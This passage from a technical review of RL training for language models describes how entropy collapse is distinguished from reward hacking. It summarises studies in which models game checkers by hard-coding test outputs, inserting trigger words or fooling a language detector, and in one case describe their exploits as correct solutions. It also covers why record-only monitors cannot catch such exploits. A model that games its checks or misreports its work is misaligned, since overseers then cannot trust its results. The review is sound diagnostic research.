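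| 1416 | collapsed again | poor | length limit already doubled |

Unlike the table, the written account describes reward as still rising at step 1302 and the agent as searching a lot. The table's figure of one search per question fits better with a reward that penalizes searches. In both versions, accuracy had fallen well before the final collapse.

Verma first suspected truncation and doubled the maximum response length, but training collapsed again. This is good evidence that the length limit was not the main cause, but Verma takes it as proof that the structure of the reward was to blame. In a later experiment, a run with a linear reward of this kind did not collapse, but its accuracy declined. The flaw in the reward therefore explains the loss of accuracy better than it explains the collapse.

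The remedy was to make the extra terms depend on the answer:

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,(w_g g-w_c c-w_d d-w_m m),\qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. But when every answer in a group is completely wrong, they all now earn zero reward and the group provides no signal. Verma warns that this can prevent learning from starting on very hard tasks.

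In version 1, entropy fell and learning stalled. In the linear-reward run, the training score rose while held-out accuracy fell. But that run's timeline has no entropy values, so it is unclear whether entropy would have distinguished the two failures.

The number of groups without a signal might also have been misleading. Under the linear reward, wrong answers could still earn different rewards, so training could still have a signal while the model learned the wrong thing. By step 1302, the most visible symptom was excessive length, which an ordinary truncation problem could easily have caused. The scores from steps 500 and 1000 are much more direct evidence of reward hacking.

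### Bundled changes and chosen stories

Verma also trained Qwen3-14B to repair software. In the first run, entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps, and the model ended up writing responses of about four tokens. Verma added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty for the second run, which did not collapse.

Verma's second version made two changes and the sixth made five, although Verma describes each of the six versions as a single change. The five were a decaying learning rate, a lower peak rate, stronger Clip-Cov, a different KL weight and a limit on turns. The sixth run stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn the task. Some combination of these settings prevented collapse, but the series does not show which ones were necessary.

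Verma dates the collapse of the fifth version to steps 18–22 in one place, but elsewhere says it was stable for about 80 steps before collapsing. Verma attributes the collapse to a constant learning rate combined with falling entropy. The fifth version also expanded the training set to about 300 tasks, which is another possible cause.

Other engineers might explain the same runs differently. In a post on training agents, Microsoft (2026) notes that people often blame such failures on entropy collapse, the optimiser or poorly controlled variance, and proposes a separate mechanism. When entropy falls and learning stops in a single run, the log seldom has enough information to rule out other explanations.

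Verma acknowledges the limits of single-seed results and recommends running at least three seeds. With a second seed, version 4 might have remained stable for longer, and version 5 might have collapsed. Writers also tend to report failures they fixed over ones nobody could explain, because those make better chapters, so a collection of such stories can't show how often each failure occurs or how often a given fix works.

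### A longer run at NVIDIA

A larger budget allows a longer training run, but it doesn't remove these problems. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks of continuous training.

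The NVIDIA team tracked entropy alongside response length, validation scores and the KL divergence from the reference model. From the start, they tried to keep entropy from falling by using an upper clipping limit of 0.4, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001, and a sampling temperature of 1.2.

The team based these choices on separate comparisons. With plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply and stayed low. Clip-higher, the KL penalty and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the drop, but the team chose clip-higher and the KL penalty because the bonus needed a carefully calibrated target. Raising the temperature alone only delayed the decline. Lowering $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ from 0.2 to 0.1 gave higher entropy, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, but worse results.

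The training itself consisted of eight consecutive runs:

| Run | Main change | What the team saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four kinds of task, without instruction following | validation scores rose, then fell |
| 2 | reset of the reference model | scores improved again |
| 3 | instruction-following data added | responses suddenly grew as the model repeated answers without ending |
| 4 and 5 | penalty for responses that didn't end properly | responses became a little shorter, then gains levelled off |
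| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two resets | scores and response length rose |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit instead of 8,000, 16 responses per prompt | small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

A reset replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and cleared the optimiser's running averages. The team did this when validation scores fell or levelled off, or when the KL divergence spiked, not in response to falling entropy.

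Each reset makes the current model the KL penalty's new reference, so in theory resets don't restore entropy. For a single token choice trained to convergence, two stages with weight $\beta$ and a reset between them give the same probabilities as one stage with weight $\beta/2$. Resets therefore loosen the penalty, which lets the model keep learning but can also let entropy fall further.

The best evidence for resets comes from the end of run 1. Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when the team continued with the same settings, but training improved again after a reset. This compares two continuations of the same run, but the reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser's state, so either change could have caused the difference. In runs 6 and 7, resets also coincided with twice as many responses per prompt, which could have restarted progress on its own.

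## Experiments in which the reward can be exploited

According to the covariance account, rewarding a rare exploit first raises entropy and then lowers it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model uses an exploit with probability 0.001 and otherwise works honestly, with a reward of 1 for the exploit and 0 for honest work. About 0.8% of groups of eight responses would then contain the exploit. One exact natural-gradient step with $\eta=0.5$ would raise the exploit's logit by 0.5 relative to that of honest work, because the two advantages always differ by 1. The exploit would reach a probability of one half in about 14 steps and 99% in about 9 more.

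| Step | Probability of the exploit | Entropy of the choice (nats) | Groups of 8 with both kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.065 | 9% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.385 | 67% |
| 14 | 52% | 0.692 | 99% |
| 18 | 89% | 0.346 | 61% |
| 23 | 99% | 0.056 | 8% |

The average reward equals the exploit's probability, so both rise from 10% to 90% in about nine steps. By the end, the rewards within nearly every group are identical and learning almost stops, as it does after an entropy collapse.

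The shape of these curves is more reliable than their timing. With plain policy gradient and the same learning rate, the probability of the exploit would take about 1,000 steps to reach 50%, staying below 1% for 900 of them, and then about 110 more to reach 99%. The timing also depends on chance, because a batch of 256 responses at the start would have only a 23% chance of containing the exploit.

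The rise in entropy might not show on a dashboard either. If the model chooses whether to exploit the reward at one token in a response of 1,000, the peak of 0.693 nats at that token adds only 0.0007 to the logged average. The text after that token affects the average far more. If honest responses average 0.3 nats per token and exploiting responses of the same length average 0.05, logged entropy falls as the exploit spreads. It rises if the exploiting text is more varied than the honest text.

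An honest skill that starts at the same probability and earns the same reward gives the same table.

### What a training record can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of this point for a checker that accepts every correct response and perhaps some wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, the responses, the checker's verdicts, the model's parameters and probabilities, and anything computed from these. Training never uses the true correctness of a response, so the record has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are exploits. A monitor that uses only the record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases. Policy entropy is a function of the model's probabilities, so the result should apply to it too.

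The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of a correct response. An engineer usually knows something about which responses are correct. For instance, anyone who reads a response that rewrites the tests can tell that it is an exploit. Only experiments can show whether exploits and honest skills usually produce different traces in practice, perhaps because exploits are easier to learn.

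Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. Copying the hint therefore earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on responses of which 30% were correct, 30% exploited the checker and 40% failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked whether the answers were actually correct in a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the test responses were correct.

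In simpler simulations by the same team, whether correct solutions or exploits came to dominate depended on the share of accepted responses that were exploits at the start. Correctness fell throughout the recorded period when that share was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and kept rising when it was 10%.

The covariance account's model of the logits suggests one reason. Suppose an exploit with probability $p_h$ and an honest solution with probability $p_c$ both earn 1, and the average reward is $\bar r$. Plain policy gradient changes the logarithm of their ratio $p_h/p_c$ by

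$$\eta\,(1-\bar r)\,(p_h-p_c)$$

The ratio of exploits to honest solutions grows only if exploits are already more common. Under natural policy gradient, the ratio doesn't change. The formula treats each behaviour as a separate entry in a lookup table, so it can't explain the run in which exploits started at 30% and later took over. Moya and colleagues attribute part of such growth to shared parameters, because an update that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones can also make exploits more likely relative to correct responses.

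### Checkers with systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into an otherwise perfect checker for sums of long decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step. Both models solved about 20% of the problems at the start and about 90% after training with the perfect checker. The researchers kept the perfect checker for measurement, so they could plot the true reward beside the training reward.

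| Fault in the checker | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| random errors at a moderate rate | slower rise, similar final level |
| rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | slower rise, similar final level |
| rejects correct answers written in English | much slower rise |
| accepts answers close to the right one | plateau below the normal level |
| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | plateau below the normal level |
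| accepts any response containing "python" | fall to almost zero |

Collapse in the paper's title refers to true reward, not entropy, which is not among the paper's main metrics.

The plateaus arose much as in the derivation. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost every response earned a reward, which left little to learn from. If the checker accepts 95% of responses, all four responses get the same reward in 81% of groups of four.

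The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a way of responding along with each word. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something like a program, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference before training by computing the average advantage that a perfect checker would give responses containing the trigger. Among common triggers, those with a negative average led to a collapse in true reward, and those with a positive average led to a plateau.

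Rare triggers with a negative value died out, although the checker rewarded them every time. In the derivation, a rewarded exploit always spreads because honest work received no reward, but these models could also earn reward by learning to do the sums. As the formula for the ratio suggests, a common honest method can displace an equally rewarded but rarer exploit. The team chose its candidate phrases from those that each appeared in 5–15% of the base model's responses, so even the rarer ones were far more common than the exploit in the table. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test a one-in-a-thousand exploit.

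The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted the damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those above the right answer or only those below it. The stricter checker made fewer errors at the start, but true reward ended lower, probably because the reward now pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

An exploit can look much like a legitimate change in behavior. In the run where the checker rejected English, almost no response earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, which earned rewards when its sums were correct. OLMo instead exploited the language detector by inserting repetitive English words that made it misclassify the text. Both models avoided the penalty and improved at the sums.

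### How soon an exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters were trained to solve programming problems. In most of the set-ups, the prompt named a test function without showing it, so the model could write its own version that was easy to pass. In the others, the prompt showed some of the tests, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses contain an exploit.

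Onset came earlier when the model generated more responses per prompt. The derivation predicts this, since an exploit with a probability of 0.001 per response appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 responses but in 6.2% of groups of 64. Engineers who use larger groups to find rare correct answers therefore also risk earlier onset.

The derivation also predicts that, all else being equal, an exploit that is more common at the start will take over sooner. In these runs, however, a model that used the exploit more often before training could take much longer to reach onset. One likely reason is that the models differed in how well they did the honest task. If honest work already succeeds 80% of the time, the exploit's advantage is only 0.2, and the 14 steps in the example become 69. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva give a similar explanation for their finding that training on easy problems first tended to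 bring onset forward. That order leaves the hard problems for later, when fewer correct responses compete with the exploit.

Onset time also varied between runs with the same settings. When the researchers used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others with identical settings, the estimate was off by 24% on average. A simulator they fitted to runs of the smaller model was off by only 11%. The timing of a jump in a single run is therefore weak evidence of its cause.

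*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models on a reward they could exploit and tracked their true reward. Some models began using the exploit after their true reward levelled off, which would be expected if exploitation competes with improvement in the true reward. Others gave up correct solutions for the exploit. Most of the models had no strong tendency to exploit the reward at the start. Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited it even after fine-tuning that primed other models of its size to do so.

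### The end states of ten coding runs

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that chance can decide which failure a training run ends in. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on short programming problems, with one test visible in the prompt and the rest hidden. The reward was 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. Ten control runs differed only in their random seed. After 120 steps, the researchers tested each model on 60 new problems.

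| End state | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| hacking | 7 | 90–100% | 1.7% |
| collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| "alive and honest" | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

They call a run collapsed if the model passes the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, and hacking if the visible pass rate exceeds the full pass rate by more than 30 percentage points. Any other run counts as alive and honest. None of the ten runs learned the task. The only run labeled alive and honest passed the visible test on five problems but fully solved none of them, so the label means only that it met neither criterion.

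These collapses are defined by test scores, and the paper doesn't report policy entropy for the ten runs, so they could be entropy collapses, entropy explosions or something else. The length penalty may be one cause. When all eight responses to a problem fail the visible test, their rewards differ only because of their length. GRPO scales even these tiny differences up to full-sized advantages, so the model learns to write less code. The reward of Verma's search agent had a similar weakness.

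Jiang and colleagues added the collapsed category because a gap between visible and full scores isn't enough to classify a run. In related runs, models that solved nothing had no gap and so counted as honest. With only ten runs, the true share of hacking runs is uncertain (the 95% interval is about 35% to 93%).

It can also be hard to tell reward hacking from entropy collapse. *RLNVR* (2025), which used rewards from real-world feedback instead of a checker, describes a run whose eight responses to a prompt were varied until about step 80 and identical after step 100. By then, the model was writing only a title and a link. The paper calls this reward hacking, arguing that identical responses give zero gradients and that the model found this safe. But training does not reward a model for having zero gradients. The printed rewards don't support the diagnosis either, averaging 0.364 in the varied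 group and 0.360 in a group from the period when responses were becoming alike. The paper prints only one group from each period, but the run looks more like an entropy collapse than an exploit, since the model lost its variety without gaining reward.

### Exploits that need little reasoning

Exploiting the reward is often easier than doing the task, so a model may be able to earn the reward well before it finishes reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measured this with a method they call TRACE. They cut off the model's reasoning at various points, made it answer immediately, and recorded the average reward at each point. The area under the resulting curve is large if a small part of the reasoning is enough to earn a high reward.

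One experiment trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, one with the correct answers leaked in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers, and one without the leak. The TRACE score rose sharply once the first model began copying the answers, and stayed flat for the second. Response length and KL divergence from the reference model changed in similar ways in both runs, so neither measure would have revealed the exploit. Such matched comparisons of an exploit with ordinary learning are rare in this literature.

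The measure detects low effort, which isn't always a sign of an exploit. A model would also earn the reward early if it had memorized the answer from its training data or if the problem were easy for it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this by using the untrained model's average score as the threshold. This assumes that the untrained model doesn't already exploit the reward.

The same experiments suggest why exploits may have no typical effect on entropy. With a checker that accepted any negative number, some models kept their reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. In a long response, one changed token would hardly affect average entropy. In programming tasks that rewarded any solution containing the word "else", the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning. That removes most of the text included in the average, so entropy could rise or fall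 a lot.

### Entropy during an exploit

A brief search found no study that logged policy entropy step by step while an exploit took over. The claim that entropy rises and then falls during the takeover is therefore inferred from the theory, as is any claim that entropy distinguishes an exploit from another kind of failure. Two studies are close enough to this to be informative.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which problems a model had seen in reinforcement learning. They added half of the problems from two AIME contests to a large training set and kept the other half out. They also used two sets of artificial logic puzzles that no model could have seen. They report that token entropy collapsed more strongly on problems that had earned rewards in training.

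This fits the covariance account. But entropy also fell on unseen problems, and Tao and colleagues found it unreliable as a signal on its own. It worked better to ask the model for a different solution and compare the entropy patterns of the two responses, which stayed more alike on problems from training. The models in this study earned their rewards with correct answers and not through an exploit, so the study suggests that low entropy on a problem is a sign of past reward, however the model obtained it.

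*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained three versions of a model on pairs of better and worse answers, each held to its starting point with a different strength $\beta$. The researchers then trained each version further to maximise the score from a learned reward model, which could be exploited, and measured true accuracy on GSM8K. The paper reports that versions with higher $\beta$ exploited the reward more, and that entropy fell further during this second stage in the high-$\beta$ version than in the low-$\beta$ one.

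That is the nearest thing to a record of entropy during reward hacking, but it covers only three versions, and the reward came from a model instead of a program. The paper also measured entropy on a small set of prompts, equal in number to the square root of the number of test problems, which would be 37 for the full GSM8K test set. It measured entropy only before and after training, so it would have missed a temporary rise in between. In its theoretical explanation, the paper claims that entropy cannot rise as $\beta$ increases, but supports this with a result that entropy cannot fall as $\beta$ increases.

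## Telling exploration failure from reward hacking by reading the traces

The table is a guide to reading the traces. In it, M marks what experiments have measured, D marks what follows from the covariance account or the arithmetic of groups, and C marks conjecture. A prompt has mixed rewards if some of its responses succeed and others fail.

| Condition | Entropy | Training reward | Prompts with mixed rewards | Held-out score | Length and text |
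|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy learning | falls quickly, then slowly (M) | rises, then levels off (M) | more at first, fewer later (M) | rises with reward (M) | fewer format errors, less garbling (M) |
| Entropy collapse | falls to near zero (M) | flattens below its maximum (M) | fewer, with many all-wrong groups left (D) | flattens, and pass@k may fall (M) | nearly identical responses within a group (M) |
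| Entropy explosion | climbs or surges (M) | erratic or falling, sometimes still high (M) | many, while chance decides success (C) | stalls or falls (M) | longer, repetitive, at worst meaningless (M) |
| Exploit found | rises slightly, then falls (D) | climbs or jumps (M) | more, then fewer, with mostly all-right groups left (D) | stalls or falls while reward rises (M) | from one changed token to a new kind of response (M) |
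| Honest breakthrough | rises slightly, then falls (D) | climbs or jumps (D) | more, then fewer, with mostly all-right groups left (D) | rises (M) | a method that holds up when someone checks it (C) |

The entry for mixed rewards in healthy learning comes from *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), in which agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Prompts with mixed rewards became more common as hard levels became solvable, and later more prompts gave nearly uniform rewards. The measured breakthrough comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Yu Wang, 2026), in which an agent's success rate on household tasks rose from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72.

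### What entropy and reward can separate

An exploit and a real breakthrough look the same in entropy, reward and mixed prompts. In a collapse, the model finds nothing new and keeps failing the same prompts. If a prompt whose responses always failed starts to produce successes, the model has sampled something new and the checker has accepted it. By Moya and colleagues' theorem, the training record alone isn't guaranteed to show whether the checker was right.

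A rising reward is weaker evidence that the model has found a new method than a prompt whose sampled answers go from all wrong to a mix of right and wrong. Reward also rises when the model uses its best existing method more often.

Experiments with a second evaluator support the claim that the traces can't show whether a model is being honest. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the pass rate climbed to 86% on the evaluator used for training, while on a separate evaluator it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. In *Countdown-Code*, which also kept the true reward out of training, the exploitation rates of two Qwen models rose from almost zero to peaks of 80–90%.

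It is less certain that the traces can reveal a lack of novelty. Just before the breakthrough in Yu Wang's agent, entropy had fallen to 0.04, and an engineer who relied on that number would have stopped the run too early. Low entropy with a flat reward shows that the model has found little lately, but it may still find something later.

A held-out score makes hacking easier to detect. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares how fast the held-out and training rewards approach their plateaus. It treats a ratio of the two rates near 1 as healthy and a ratio near 0 as a sign of hacking. But overfitting, as in Jin and colleagues' Llama runs, would also produce a low ratio, so someone still has to read samples to find the cause.

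### A diagnostic procedure

The checks below are ordered roughly by effort, starting with the easiest. Faults in the logging and the checker come first because they can look like any other problem. Verma describes a case in which training and evaluation format the prompt differently. Reward rises and the held-out score falls, as in reward hacking, but format errors are common in evaluation and absent in training. Verma also warns that the format reward can reach 1.0 while accuracy stays at 0, sometimes only because the answer extractor is written for a different notation. Running the checker on a few dozen answers already known to be right or wrong catches many such faults.

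The same check covers numerical faults. Petrenko and colleagues found that numerical precision affects entropy, and *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* reports that a growing mismatch between the sampling and training programs is often the earliest sign of training collapse. A fault may not have caused the failure, since the model may never use a flaw in the checker, and a mismatch can be an effect of the instability as well as its cause.

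The timing of entropy and reward comes next:

| What the traces show | Likely meaning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| entropy reaches its floor, then reward flattens | collapse | the model has mastered the prompts it can solve |
| entropy climbs, then reward becomes erratic | explosion | longer responses that hit the length limit |
| reward jumps and entropy moves with it | a new behaviour is spreading | a change in the mix of prompts |
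| reward jumps and entropy stays put | a short exploit or a corrected answer format | a change to the checker |

This check needs unsmoothed values. In the earlier calculation, a rare exploit went from 10% to 90% of responses in about nine steps, and a 20-step moving average would make that rise appear to take nearly 30 steps. Even with good data, the order of events doesn't prove cause. In Cui and colleagues' runs, entropy fell and accuracy rose together from the start.

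The engineer then counts all-right and all-wrong groups separately. A growing number of all-wrong groups suggests an exploration failure, especially if they include prompts that the model used to solve sometimes. A growing number of all-right groups can mean either that the model has mastered the task or that it is exploiting the reward. The count should use only the task outcome, because bonuses and penalties for length or format can hide groups in which every response fails.

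Rescoring saved responses is the first check that can distinguish reward hacking from real success. It requires responses from before, during and after the change in reward, and a second checker, such as hidden tests or a human reviewer, that doesn't share the original checker's weaknesses. Some experiments include a second score from the start. For example, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewards agreement with the majority answer but also records whether each answer is correct.

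A small sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If 10% of accepted responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 26%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 responses.

Samples can also mislead. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the model at first explained its exploits as correct solutions and only later acknowledged that they failed the task. A reader who relied on the explanations would have missed the early exploits. The held-out score also began to fall well before exploits became frequent. During that interval, many solutions satisfied the training evaluator but only part of a separate evaluator, so a sample would have shown a gap between the two but few blatant exploits.

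The last and most expensive check is to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with more exploration. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter research agent. Their software declares a collapse when, for several checks in a row,

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

Here $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are the averages of entropy and the outcome score over the $w$ updates up to $u$, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are tolerances. Requiring a flat outcome score keeps the rule from flagging runs that lose entropy while they learn. But an exploit that has already spread to nearly every response also produces falling entropy and a flat score, so the rule can't distinguish it from exploration failure.

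To fix the problem, *Long-MDR* restored the model and optimiser from step 20, raised the entropy bonus weight to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. The new branch reached a higher validation score than the original. This is weak evidence that exploration was the problem, since the lower learning rate could also have helped. The final validation also allowed the agent 75 turns with its tools, and on the same benchmark the finished agent scored 42.3% with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50.

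A better test changes only the exploration setting and runs several branches with the change and several without. Single branches are unreliable because results can differ widely between seeds. When Yu Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model with identical settings and different seeds, one run dropped to zero success and stayed there for 130 steps, while another recovered from three zero scores and ended at about 72%. The branches also have to start early enough. In the same study, nothing Wang tried after a collapse caused by the prediction reward restored success.

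| Reward in the branches | Held-out score | Suggests | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | too little exploration held the run back | few seeds, or a second setting that changed |
| rises | flat or falls | wider sampling found an exploit | overfitting |
| flat | flat | the problems are beyond the model | the checkpoint was already too narrow |
| falls | falls | the increase was too large | the original problem remains open |

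### Three invented runs

The numbers in this example are invented. Three runs train the same model on the same programming problems, with groups of eight and a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. They are alike at step 100. By step 200, all three have a flat reward and very low entropy.

| | All runs, step 100 | Run A, step 200 | Run B, step 200 | Run C, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
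| Training reward | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All-right groups | 15% | 46% | 70% | 71% |
| All-wrong groups | 20% | 44% | 10% | 11% |
| Mixed groups | 65% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Responses that pass hidden tests | 40% | 45% | 22% | 74% |

The engineer finds no fault in the logs. In run A, entropy reached its floor at step 130 and reward flattened at step 150. In runs B and C, reward jumped around step 125 and entropy rose a little before it dropped. Run A also had more than twice as many all-wrong groups at step 200 as at step 100. If both counts cover the same prompts, more than half of the prompts that were all-wrong at step 200 had at least one success at step 100, so the model has lost solutions it once had.

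Up to this point runs B and C look the same, but they differ on the hidden tests. In run B, at least 58 of every 80 accepted responses fail. In run C, about 6 in 80 fail, which ordinary bugs could explain. The engineer reads 40 accepted responses from run B and finds 29 that just return the expected outputs of the visible tests.

For run A, the engineer trains three branches from step 100 with a higher upper clipping limit and three without. The branches with the higher limit reach rewards of about 0.60 and pass the hidden tests 54% of the time, while the others repeat the original result. This supports the diagnosis of exploration failure. If the hidden-test pass rate had stayed at 45%, the extra reward would more likely have come from an exploit. Run B needs a better checker before anyone raises its entropy, and run C probably needs harder problems.

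### Symptom guides and published thresholds

Verma's book contains the most practical symptom guide among these sources. Chapter 114 recommends watching entropy, the mean and spread of reward, KL divergence from the reference model, the size of the gradient and the rate of format errors. Chapter 115 then lists three kinds of collapse:

- In entropy collapse, entropy slides from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the responses become identical.
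- In advantage collapse, every response in a group earns the same reward.
- In late collapse, a run fails suddenly after a long stable period, as in Verma's fifth software-repair run.

Distinguishing entropy collapse from advantage collapse is useful when groups are uniform because the prompts are too easy or too hard. Verma proposes to tell them apart by the share of uniform groups, but entropy collapse also makes groups uniform, so entropy itself is the better guide. If groups are uniform while entropy is high, the choice of prompts is probably the cause. Verma also attributes entropy collapse to equal clipping limits, although Jin and colleagues' model lost most of its entropy without any clipping.

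Chapter 116 covers failures in which reward stops tracking quality. Its entry on reward hacking describes a flat or rising reward, growing KL divergence, nonsensical text and a falling score from an independent judge, usually between steps 50 and 150. The judge's score is the most useful of these signs, because the rest of the entry describes one kind of exploit, based on repetition, and an entropy explosion can look much the same. The timing also doesn't fit Verma's own search agent, whose held-out accuracy fell between steps 500 and 1,000.

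Several sources publish numerical thresholds:

| Source | Threshold | Meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Verma | entropy below 0.10 for about 10 steps | imminent collapse |
| Verma | KL divergence above about 0.5 | excessive drift |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | reward variance below 10% of its early average for 5 iterations | a lost learning signal |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | validation success below 1% in 5 evaluations | a failed run |
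| Yu Wang | entropy has declined, predictions at least 95% accurate, episodes at least 95% of the maximum length | collapse caused by a prediction reward |
| Deng, Bie and Ponomareva | an exploit in half of the responses | onset of reward hacking |

Verma calls the numbers in the book "starting points, not universals", and the entropy floor is one example. Jin and colleagues' standard run with four updates per batch ended at 0.018 nats with good average accuracy, and Yu Wang's agent was at 0.04 just before its breakthrough, yet both would have set off the alarm. In the Sokoban experiments of *RAGEN-2*, the reported entropy of the reasoning ranged from about 1.3 to 5.3, so the alarm would not have gone off even in runs that failed.

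The averaging method alone can determine whether a run crosses the entropy threshold. If a batch consists of a 100-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token and a 10,000-token response with an average of 0.05, averaging over responses gives 0.275 nats per token, while averaging over all tokens gives 0.054.

A threshold set relative to the run's starting value, like the one for reward variance, avoids some of these problems, but success can also trigger it. With rewards of 0 and 1, a model that solves each prompt half the time has a variance of 0.25, and the variance falls below a tenth of that once the model succeeds more than 97.4% of the time.

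Yu Wang's combined rule did better than a single threshold. It detected all three collapses that were not used to set it, between 13 and 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. But it depends on the accuracy of the agent's predictions, which most training runs don't measure. For those runs, it is safest to set a threshold using healthy runs with the same model, data and software. Even then, if the threshold is the lowest entropy seen in ten such runs, the next healthy run has a 1 in 11 chance of going below it.

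### Stable entropy with reasoning that ignores the input

Wang, Gui and colleagues describe a failure that the procedure can miss, because the entropy trace can look healthy throughout. In template collapse, an agent still writes varied reasoning for each prompt, but the reasoning no longer depends on what the prompt contains. With $X$ for the prompt and $Z$ for the reasoning, the total variety of reasoning has two parts:

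$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies within a prompt, and it is what the usual entropy trace estimates. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. Suppose there are eight equally likely prompts, each with its own four equally likely lines of reasoning. Conditional entropy is 1.386 nats and mutual information is 2.079 nats. If all the prompts come to share the same four lines, conditional entropy stays at 1.386 nats but mutual information drops to zero.

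To estimate mutual information in training, the team takes each piece of reasoning and has the model compute its probability after every prompt in the batch. With $P$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, the estimate is

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big[\log p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_j p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)\Big]$$

where $Z_{i,k}$ is the reasoning in response $k$ to prompt $i$ and $|Z_{i,k}|$ is its length in tokens. A simpler version counts how often the true prompt makes the reasoning most probable. With eight prompts, pure guesswork would give 12.5%.

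Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and data filters, the best mutual-information measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The team explains template collapse by a weak learning signal. When all attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty dominate the update, and they act on every prompt in the same way. To test this, they trained four Sokoban agents on prompts with different amounts of reward variance:

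| Reward variance of the prompts used | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information follows success fairly well here and entropy doesn't, but a correlation of 0.39 is modest. Other results in the paper show that the measure can fail. When the team selected Sokoban training data by response length, the true prompt was the best match for 91% of the reasoning, yet success peaked at 16% and training collapsed. With one variant of the reward-variance filter, the match rate was only 36%, but success reached 45%. The paper's claim that entropy stays stable also needs qualifying, because entropy spiked in its main example as mutual information fell. An engineer would have had to watch for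 rises in entropy as well as drops to notice this.

Mutual information doesn't identify reward hacking either, because an exploit that works the same way on every prompt would presumably lower it, but so might a legitimate method that applies to many problems. It is best used to decide which samples to read when comparing the reasoning for different prompts.

### Decisive tokens and exploits with many forms

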